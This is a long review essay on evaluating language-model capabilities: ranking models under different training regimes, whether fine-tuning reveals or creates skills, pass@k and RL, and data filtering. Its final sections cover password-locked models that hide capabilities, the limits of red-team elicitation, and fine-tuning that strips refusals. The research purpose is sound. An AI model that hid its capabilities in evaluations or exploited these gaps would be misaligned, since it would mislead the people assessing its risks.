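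On a test of medical diagnosis with four possible conditions, the same preparation raised Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, slightly worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. The first stage was essential here. Without it, one Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time always wins a majority vote. The method does not suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers rarely look alike, and the researchers have not tried it on tasks with many steps of interaction.

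### Test demands that weigh more on small models

Models can differ in how well they cope with a test even if they have had the same practice. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies an idea from research on children to language models. A child may fail a task because of a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding the experimenter's question. These demands affect younger children more, and Hu and Frank predicted that they would also affect less capable language models more.

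Researchers tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, measuring each ability with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding method was to ask the model which sentence was more correct, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities it gave to the two. For reasoning by analogy, they had the model either write the missing digits of a pattern or choose among given answers.

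The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the difference shrank as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for grammar, analogies and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for trick questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. The Pythia models mostly did not follow it. Within a single training run, abilities also appeared earlier with the less demanding methods.

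On the analogy test, part of the small models' apparent gain may be luck, because a model that guesses will sometimes pick the right option but will almost never write the right digits. The grammar test does not have this problem, since guessing scores 50% with either method, but its result is statistically the weakest of the three ($p = 0.046$).

A demanding test therefore exaggerates the gap between small and large models, and it may rank two models in the wrong order if one handles the format better. Researchers can fine-tune the models on the format, or read off their probabilities, which leaves the weights unchanged. Neither remedy is always neutral. Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer demands as purer, not easier, but deciding which difficulties are irrelevant requires first deciding what the ability is. For example, a model that answers questions from the public needs to understand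 them, so understanding the question is part of the ability being tested.

### Apes, children and machines

Psychologists faced these problems when they compared species, and several writers on AI have drawn on their experience. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control hides some of what they know.

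Firestone describes a species-fair comparison as one that allows for the different constraints on humans and machines. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, place machine limits on the human, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The third option does not treat the two identically and resembles tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

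Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, show how rarely comparisons of apes and children have met this standard. They examined nine prominent studies that each reported children were better than apes at some social skill, such as understanding pointing. All nine tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, and used different procedures for the two groups. The apes had mostly grown up in institutions, with little experience of people pointing at things, while the children had seen it every day. In most of the studies the ages of the two groups did not overlap, and one compared one-year-old children with apes averaging 19 years old.

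The children's advantage over apes tended to shrink when the two groups' upbringing or test conditions were more alike. In one study, the apes as a group did worse than the children at finding hidden objects by following a pointing hand, but the only two apes raised among people did about as well as the children. Two animals are weak evidence about a species, but their results suggest that upbringing matters. In another study, about half of the children pointed from where they sat at a toy out of reach, while none of the ten apes gestured at food before moving as close to it as they could. But the food was six metres away, and the toys were less than two. When Leavens and colleagues showed food to 166 chimpanzees at about the distance used for the children, half of them signalled from where they were.

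Studies that rank models with different training histories have been compared to early intelligence tests in the United States Army. Recent immigrants scored lower on those tests than immigrants who had lived in the country longer, and a psychologist attributed this to the newcomers' descent rather than to their unfamiliarity with English and American customs. He later withdrew the claim.

Other reviews of animal research reach similar conclusions. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* attributes several supposed differences between species to details such as the number of training examples. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes chimpanzees that had a deprived upbringing for their first two years and later did worse on a test of flexible learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, even though both groups had lived in the same facility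 for the six years before the test.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the idea of species-fair comparison to language models. In one of their examples, an early study found that people handled the grammar of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

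Millière and Rathkopf write that limits on computation can hide a competence, as unsuitable test demands can. A model may fail when it must answer at once but succeed, with the same weights, when it can produce intermediate steps. They also describe interference inside the network. For instance, a network learning modular addition may already contain a general method while memorized answers still spoil its results on new sums.

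### Morgan's canon and its limits

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that an animal's behaviour should never be explained by a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough. This rule, now called Morgan's canon, is also useful for interpreting many benchmark results. The newer models' lead on MMLU, for example, turned out to come from familiarity with lettered options rather than greater knowledge.

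The rule gives little guidance on failure, however, and applying it to only one side distorts a comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, testers routinely ask whether an ape that follows a pointing finger has merely learned a habit, but they seldom ask this about a child.

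Leavens and colleagues also question treating learning and understanding as alternatives. Enough experience might produce a higher ability, in apes as in children, but when an animal's results improve during an experiment, researchers often conclude that it learned a simple rule and lacks the higher ability. Applied to language models, this means that needing practice before a test is not in itself a sign of either lesser or hidden capacity.

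### Is there an order that no training regime can change?

An invented example helps to separate three answers. Suppose three models get these scores after different amounts of preparation:

| Preparation | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| 1,000 examples | 66 | 70 | 50 |
| 100,000 examples | 75 | 78 | 55 |

**Every ranking is relative to a regime.** On this view, if X is better without preparation and Y is better with it, neither is better overall. The large changes of rank on GSM8K, the reversals between architectures and the ease of influencing a leaderboard all support this view. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the mathematics of voting to analyse a developer who trains on some of a leaderboard's datasets. If the leaderboard combines rankings in a way that never lowers a model's position for doing better on one dataset, the developer's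 best plan is to gain as much as possible on each dataset chosen, so a model's position partly reflects how hard its developer tried to raise it.

A ranking of models can depend on the training regime and still hardly change from one regime to the next. Zhang and colleagues prepared models for 24 different benchmarks and found similar rankings, which should have differed greatly if rankings varied freely with training. The relativist is right that no score exists without some course of training, but the more useful question is how much a ranking changes, and that has to be settled by experiment.

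**Equal preparation uncovers a real order of potential.** On this view, Y had more potential all along. The best evidence is that base models that were better at predicting new text before fine-tuning mostly ranked higher later. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found something similar within training runs. Saved copies of a model that were more likely to get at least one of several attempts right generally did better after reinforcement learning.

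The word "potential" is still too strong. In the table, Y leads only with some preparation, and with other numbers the order might change again between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

Equal preparation is also hard to define. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 models to compare them on equal terms, seven got worse at the usual learning rate, so the team used a lower rate for those seven.

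The measured ranking also compares finished models rather than their designs. Giving all the models the same short training at the end doesn't remove the differences in their pretraining, so if Y beats X, the cause may be Y's architecture or its earlier data. Because the main factor follows compute so closely, "potential" may mostly measure the amount of pretraining. The ranking is still useful for choosing a base model to fine-tune, although two benchmarks will disagree about the order of one pair of models in eight.

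**Only proofs, or a lead under every reasonable regime, give an order free of regimes.** Write $S(X, r)$ for the score of model X after preparation $r$, and let $R$ be the set of reasonable preparations. X dominates Y if

$$S(X, r) \ge S(Y, r) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ in } R,$$

with a strict lead for at least one. In the table, X and Y both dominate Z, and neither dominates the other, so this view leaves those two unranked.

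Proofs such as the memory limit on copying fully meet this standard, but they cover few tasks. Dominance covers more tasks, but it is much harder to establish than to refute. Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, but its lead disappeared when the models were given equal preparation. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed their base model both before and after preparation, which makes them a better candidate for dominance, though many other kinds of preparation remain untested.

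Choosing $R$ also requires the judgment that this view was meant to avoid. Adding regimes to $R$ can remove a strict ordering that held before, and if $R$ includes learning rates at which one design fails to train at all, very few designs can be ranked. Comparing models under the same $r$ may also be unfair, as the shared settings of NAS-Bench-201 were. One could instead compare each model's best score over $R$, similar to Firestone's tasks fitted to each species. That ranks all three models, with Y at 78, X at 75 and Z at 55, but the order depends on the budget, and X comes first if the budget allows no preparation.

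The evidence fits the second view better than the first when models differ greatly in compute and the tasks are short questions with training examples. For models with similar compute, nobody has shown that a stable order exists. If which model leads depends on the fine-tuning data, the lead is no reason to call either model more capable.

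## When does further training reveal a capacity, and when does it create one?

A short period of further training made one of Wang and Heckel's base models much better at competition maths. The training may have taught the model some mathematics, or the model may already have been able to solve the problems and only learned to answer in a usable form. The scores would be the same either way, so to choose between these explanations we need to know what it means for a model to have a capability that nobody has yet seen it use.

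### Trying and succeeding

A simple but overly broad definition is that a model has a capability if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions, including the prompt, the method for choosing each output token, and anything else an experimenter can change without changing the weights. This definition allows for failures caused by bad prompts, but it also counts models that succeed without having the capability. A chat model that receives the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" gives the right sum without adding the numbers. A model that has memorized the answers to a test also does well on it every time.

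Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can swim if they would swim if they tried. The conditional account of model capabilities is based on this idea. On this account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions and across many questions, its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

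Being directed at the task stands in for trying, but it requires only a pattern of behaviour, not intentions. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model with the "57" prompt fails the first check. A wrong answer can pass both checks, so failed attempts still count as attempts. To test a capability, an experimenter runs such checks, discards the outputs that were not attempts and scores the rest. If few attempts remain, a high score is only weak evidence of the capability.

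Training and prompting can change how often a model attempts a task or how often its attempts succeed. Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests makes it attempt them less often, but usually has little effect on how often its attempts succeed. Worked examples in a prompt make attempts more likely, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

The account has trouble with a model that never tries. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt could get around it, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can do the task. One fix is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. An action is more available the more probability the model gives to the outputs that would carry it out. This seems right, but it makes having a capability depend on a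 probability, which comes in degrees.

### Having an ability and being able to acquire one

A fluent French speaker can speak French even while silent, whereas a person who has never studied it can speak it only in the weaker sense that they could learn. Aristotle drew this distinction using grammar as his example. It matters for neural networks because a large network could learn a great many tasks with enough suitable training, so we learn little about a particular model from knowing that it has a capacity in the weaker sense.

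The conditional account distinguishes the two senses by identifying a model with its architecture and weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a different model. Suppose a base model fails with every prompt anyone tries, but a version fine-tuned on five examples succeeds. The fine-tuned model has the capability, but the base model has it only if some untried prompt or sampling method would have worked, and nobody can try them all.

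Proponents of the account therefore treat fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model. If fine-tuning succeeds with very little compute compared with pretraining, the original model probably had the capability already. Similarly, someone who speaks fluent French after a five-minute reminder, rather than two years of lessons, must have known it before. But the proponents see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights, so the argument depends on where they set the threshold for "very little" compute.

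A model can store the relevant information and still lack a capability. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but failed when they tried to answer questions about them. On the conditional account, these models lacked the capability, although their weights held all the facts they needed.

### Counting examples and bits

The number of training examples needed can help show whether training revealed a capacity or created it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models to hide some of their capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations without the password was often enough to restore a hidden capability in full. Training on one capability could also restore others locked with the same password, or even a different one. Demonstrations of one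 skill are unlikely to have taught the others from scratch, so this is good evidence that the training revealed capabilities the models already had.

However, a few examples can also teach something new if the new thing is small. One sentence is enough to state a stranger's birthday. A better measure would count how much information the model takes in, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example. Measured in bits, this is the length of the message needed to tell the model the right answer, given what it already predicts. Let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the final model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

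$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, so its total loss above that final level is $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 questions, so its total above the same level is about $1{,}000 \times 0.45 = 450$ bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had about 50 times as much to learn.

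A single example can be enough when training only has to select among skills the model already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one worked example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Picking one task out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes only 10 bits of information. Teaching a new task takes more examples if the task has many separate parts. With 100 unrelated concepts and examples drawn at random, it takes 519 examples on average just to include every concept at least once.

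Donoway and colleagues report that the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when a model already has the capability, but rises at first when the model lacks it, because early examples become more useful once the model has seen enough of the others. Learning the answer format can disguise this difference, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that controlled what the model knew beforehand. Teaching a model a related skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator, cut the information thresholds for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. The target task then showed the pattern of a capability the model already had. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar patterns for reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, and finds that a few bits from a single example can often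 bring out much of a model's best performance.

The measure depends on the optimizer and its settings. A badly chosen learning rate could slow the appearance of a capacity the model already has, making it look as if training created it. The theory also covers only training on example answers, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning.

### Changing a hundred weights

Training can also be limited in what it teaches by restricting how many weights it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version can be recovered by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The result held across several model families, sizes and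 kinds of task.

If each weight takes up 16 bits, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two sentences of plain text. However much data the training used, it could add no more than this to the model, because the other weights stayed as pretraining had left them. Two sentences could tell a capable person which task to do and how to lay out the answer, but could hardly teach them mathematics. Because the 100 weights were chosen at random, the model must have been easy to push towards the task by changing almost any small set of weights.

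By the same arithmetic, ten thousand weights hold up to 20,000 bytes, which is several pages of text and could include new facts or a new method. Recovering the first half of the gap is therefore much better evidence of an existing capability than recovering the rest. But if full fine-tuning mostly taught the answer format, as it did in some of the benchmark comparisons, recovering half of the gap may show only that the format is easy to learn.

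Some interventions change no weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations of a small base model with those of its further-trained version, and averaged the differences into a direction for each layer. They translated these directions into the activation space of a larger base model and added them to its activations as it answered. Directions from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights raised the 14-billion-weight base model's score on a maths test from 61.1% to 71.3%. The fully trained version of the larger model scored 67.8%.

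This suggests that the larger base model could already do much of the mathematics. But the added directions contain thousands of numbers, more than the hundred weights above, and they came from a model that had gone through the further training, so they may contain some information from that training. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the method worked better when pretraining had developed the capability more strongly, as one would expect if the method mainly reveals existing capabilities.

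### Success over many attempts

The third measure leaves the model alone and lets it try repeatedly. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always look incapable on a test that allows one attempt, but over 100 attempts it has about an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of succeeding at least once.

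A higher average success rate can hide losses on individual problems. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Further training could raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average | After training, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training seems to have made the model far more capable when we measure it on one attempt, but seems to have halved what it can do when we allow 100 attempts.

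### Does reinforcement learning add new skills?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's final answers or tests its code. Many people believed this training gave models new ways of reasoning. They compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, allowing each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

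The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

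A model that gets hundreds of tries may reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in less than 5% of its tries, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. The results were the same on programming tests, which are also very hard to pass by luck. The team also showed that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

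Training on another model's reasoning had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model however many attempts they were allowed. Models trained this way also kept their lead after Wang and Heckel prepared the models equally, so they had probably learned something new from the stronger model's solutions.

Reinforcement learning can also create a capacity. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and reached superhuman strength at Go through reinforcement learning. Random play gives every winning game some tiny probability, but nobody would say that the untrained program could already play Go. A language model that picked its tokens at random would likewise write any proof eventually, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a given ten-token answer only about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. By contrast,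 a base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts clearly has much of what the problem requires, though it is still far from being able to solve it reliably.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) centre their argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* on that unreliability. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Slightly more than doubling the success rate per step therefore makes the model about 70 times more likely to solve the whole problem.

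To test this, they invented calculations in four algebraic systems, including one based on cipher machines and one on knitting instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

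Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by improving old ones. Much of their disagreement with Yue's team depends on how many attempts a model gets. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In Wang's example of a problem with five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, a model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, and the problem would count as outside its capabilities. With 1,024 attempts, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time, and Yue's criterion would then count the problem as solvable before training.

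The experiment still shows that the models learned to complete long chains although reinforcement learning had never rewarded them for completing one, which a large number of samples would not show. This agrees with Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that practice on short chains carries over to longer ones.

Other studies report larger gains. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yuan, Cheng, Park and their colleagues, who found substantial increases in pass@k on artificial tasks that require a model to combine simpler skills. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports that a small model solved some problems after prolonged reinforcement learning that its base model had failed in every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result, so these findings limit their conclusion to the training runs they examined.

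Training can also take capabilities away. The Llama and Gemma models in the algebra experiment got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly avoided this. A falling pass@k may therefore mean that training has overwritten a skill, or that it has made the model so consistent that it repeats the same mistake. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's outputs as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but remained below the base model's.

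### Knowledge that was never there

All these measures start with a model that has finished pretraining. The opposite approach is to remove a topic from the pretraining text and see how hard it is to put back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the text. For the others, the team removed documents related to biological threats, about 8% of the total in pretraining, and replaced them with other text so that every model received the same amount of training.

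The team measured knowledge with a public set of questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not affect the models' general knowledge or common sense.

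For comparison, they took the unfiltered model and applied "circuit breaking", a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. At first this suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. They then fine-tuned all the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing topic, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models still scored low, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking.

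Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic quickly restored the circuit-broken model's knowledge of it. The articles could not have supplied the missing facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models at all.

A model's ignorance after filtering is better evidence that it lacks a capacity than a refusal is. A model that refuses may have every fact and skill the task needs, and a small amount of training can make it attempt the task. The filtered models had no comparable knowledge or skills to bring out, so more prompting or a few examples would not help them.

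Even here, the filtered models lacked only the facts. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the models answered questions about it well, so they could still read and reason about the topic. Removing facts is probably easier than removing a skill such as arithmetic, which a model can learn from many kinds of text.

The fine-tuning was also a limited test of whether a model could relearn the topic. It used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the number used in pretraining, and the text may have lacked the varied wordings that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed before they could use a fact. Longer or better-designed fine-tuning would presumably have taught the filtered models the topic, but that would not show that they already had the knowledge.

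### Is there a sharp line?

In some cases the answer is clear. A password-locked model already has the capability that training reveals, while a model that has never read certain facts has to be taught them. Donoway and colleagues measured how many bits each trained weight could take in before training a small set of weights did worse than training all of them, and found that this threshold differed roughly a hundredfold between the two kinds of learning. They have no theory that explains these thresholds, though, and tasks they didn't test could fall in between.

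Their own experiment gives a reason to expect intermediate cases. If a model that has been taught a skill beforehand needs only a prompt or a few examples for a task it would otherwise have to be taught, then stopping the earlier teaching halfway should leave the model somewhere in between. The results for small sets of weights are consistent with this. As the number of weights grows, the share of the gap that training recovers follows a smooth S-shaped curve, with no visible boundary between revealing a capacity and creating one.

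A single course of training can also both reveal a capacity and create one. In the algebra experiment, the models could already perform some of the steps and string steps together, but they could not finish a long chain reliably. Most of what training revealed about the steps could have been measured beforehand. Training also made each step accurate enough for the whole chain to work. Whether to call this a new capability depends partly on how the model is used. The base model could already solve many of the problems for someone who can easily check answers and try a thousand times, but not for someone who needs the first answer to be right.

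The difference between revealing a capacity and creating one is a matter of degree, but experiments can still help locate the boundary. The most informative comparison gives the same further training to two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included the relevant material. If the first model improves after ten examples and the second needs a million, the ten examples revealed a capacity that came from pretraining. If both improve at the same rate, the further training created it. O'Brien and colleagues could make this comparison because they pretrained every model themselves. Most models in use have no counterpart pretrained without the relevant material, so researchers have to infer what the comparison would have shown from the amount of further training alone.

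## What can an evaluation rule out about hidden capabilities?

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score may mean the model lacks the capability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or training to get a model to perform as well as it can.

A success in an evaluation is stronger evidence about a capability than a failure. Let $S(e)$ be the model's score under elicitation method $e$, and let $c$ be the score that counts as dangerous. If even one method gives $S(e) \ge c$, the model has the capability, provided the result is not due to luck or leaked answers. A failure shows only that none of the tested methods reached $c$.

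Even when a model succeeds, evaluators need to check that the prompt did not supply the capability being tested. Greenblatt and Roger count a model as having a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply that capability. For translating French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. They acknowledge that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that works may be hard to find. Small details can affect performance, and they cite a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

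Users may also make far more attempts than testers do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 500 attempts, testers who make 100 attempts will probably see no success, while users who make 5,000 in total should expect about ten.

### From a failed test to an upper bound

Let $T$ be the set of methods that the testers try and $U$ the set that later users will try. The failed test rules out danger from those users if

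$$\max_{e \in U} S(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in T} S(e) + \delta \;<\; c,$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The testers' best method must therefore come within $\delta$ of anything that users will manage, and the score plus the margin must still fall below the threshold. The set $U$ must also stay put. It grows whenever somebody publishes a better prompting technique, connects the model to new tools or gets permission to fine-tune it.

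Safety claims differ greatly in how they handle modifications to a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two sample arguments. The first is that a system could cause serious harm, but its developer restricts it, will not modify it to remove the restriction, and will not let anyone steal its weights. The second is that the system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the evidence offered is that it refuses forbidden requests. This evidence does not support the claim, because a model that refuses a request may still be capable of carrying it out, and Greenblatt and Roger cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning removed refusals.

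*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most detailed account of when an evaluation can bound risk. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluators choose the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a similar test task, elicit the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate to the real deployment.

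A red team deliberately attacks the system to represent dangerous users. Its results put a bound on what those users could get the model to do only if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research compares the two groups by labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The contractors are not more skilled than everyone who publishes methods for improving models, but they can read the same publications as the terrorists.

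This comparison assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If they change, developers can test a conservative version of the current deployment and repeat the test as methods improve. This works only while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because a developer can't withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it, and no red team can do in advance all the work that the research community will later do on it.

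A model may also do better in use than in the test because real inputs bring out something that the test inputs did not. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can guard against this, but only under two assumptions: that whatever held the model back in the test also holds it back on the training examples, and that training then removes it. Several ordinary things can go wrong:

- With only ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing, the cause of a low score on one test task may not occur in any training task.
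- Demonstrations by people may be worse than what the model could do in its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to imitate people might lower their performance.
- Expert demonstrations are expensive, and the developer may have too few of them.
- If a single success on any of a large number of tasks would be dangerous, even rare underperformance matters, and training may not remove it because it hardly affects the loss.

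Redwood Research accepts simplified arguments from developers who have not yet resolved all of this, provided others can follow the arguments and the developer has good reasons for each simplification. It also accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin is large enough, though it is unclear how anyone could know how far the elicitation falls short.

### Planting a capability and looking for it

Nobody knows the full capabilities of an ordinary model, so researchers can't directly measure how much a test misses. They get around this by hiding a known capability in a model and trying to recover it. The password-locked models in Greenblatt and Roger's main experiments had about 7 billion weights and imitated a weaker model whenever the password was missing. Researchers can measure how much capability was hidden by testing the model with the password.

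The number of demonstrations needed depended on the task. For programming and competition maths, where answers are long, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information and is easier to memorize.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it trained on. On a task that asked for criticism of faulty code, even training on the reference answers did not restore full performance, probably because reinforcement learning had raised the hidden skill above the level of those answers. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens conclusions from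 Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations written by an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than the people or models that demonstrate it.

Evaluators who can recognise good answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism, as long as the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes right. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution that could be rewarded.

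Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that the researchers had never locked helped much less. Evaluators who train a model only on harmless substitutes for a dangerous task might therefore leave the dangerous capability hidden.

These experiments mostly tested training, and their locked models were a poor test of prompting because nobody had made them resist clever prompts. Hofstätter and colleagues compared the methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used ordinary password-locked models and a more resistant kind built with circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds, while steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden capability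 of the more resistant models. Combining methods also helped. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access it needs. Failure to find a capability by prompting alone is weaker evidence of its absence than failure after fine-tuning, especially for tasks with long answers.

Capabilities hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than those that ordinary training leaves latent. A password lock can be a simple rule, to answer badly unless the password appears, which a little training can overturn. For most tasks, Greenblatt and Roger had also trained a separate copy of the base model to do well, then taught the locked model to imitate that copy's answers when the password was present. This may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. They partly tested this concern with transformers of 18 million weights that computed chains of simple functions. Models locked from the start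 of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. That is still a small number, but the experiment used a toy task and still relied on a password lock.

Redwood Research points out a limit that better experiments can't remove. Researchers can plant a level of performance in a model and recover it only if somebody already knows how to produce that performance, so the experiments provide no evidence about abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

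Within that limit, evaluators can use the experiments to choose a margin. For example, a model might score 30% on a test where 50% counts as dangerous. If the same methods recovered 75% of a planted capability, the evaluators could estimate the model's true level as 30/0.75, or 40%, which is below the threshold. If the methods recovered only half, the estimate would be 60%, and the low score would not rule out a dangerous capability. The estimate assumes that natural capabilities are no harder to recover than planted ones, so a careful evaluator would allow a larger margin.

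### What developers tested and conceded in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work in many steps), but says that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might reveal further capabilities.

Its main correction concerns refusals. GPT-6 Astra declined many biology questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI also reported each score with refusals counted as correct answers. Three of the tests, with thresholds based on the performance of human experts, came out as follows:

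| Test | Score | With refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

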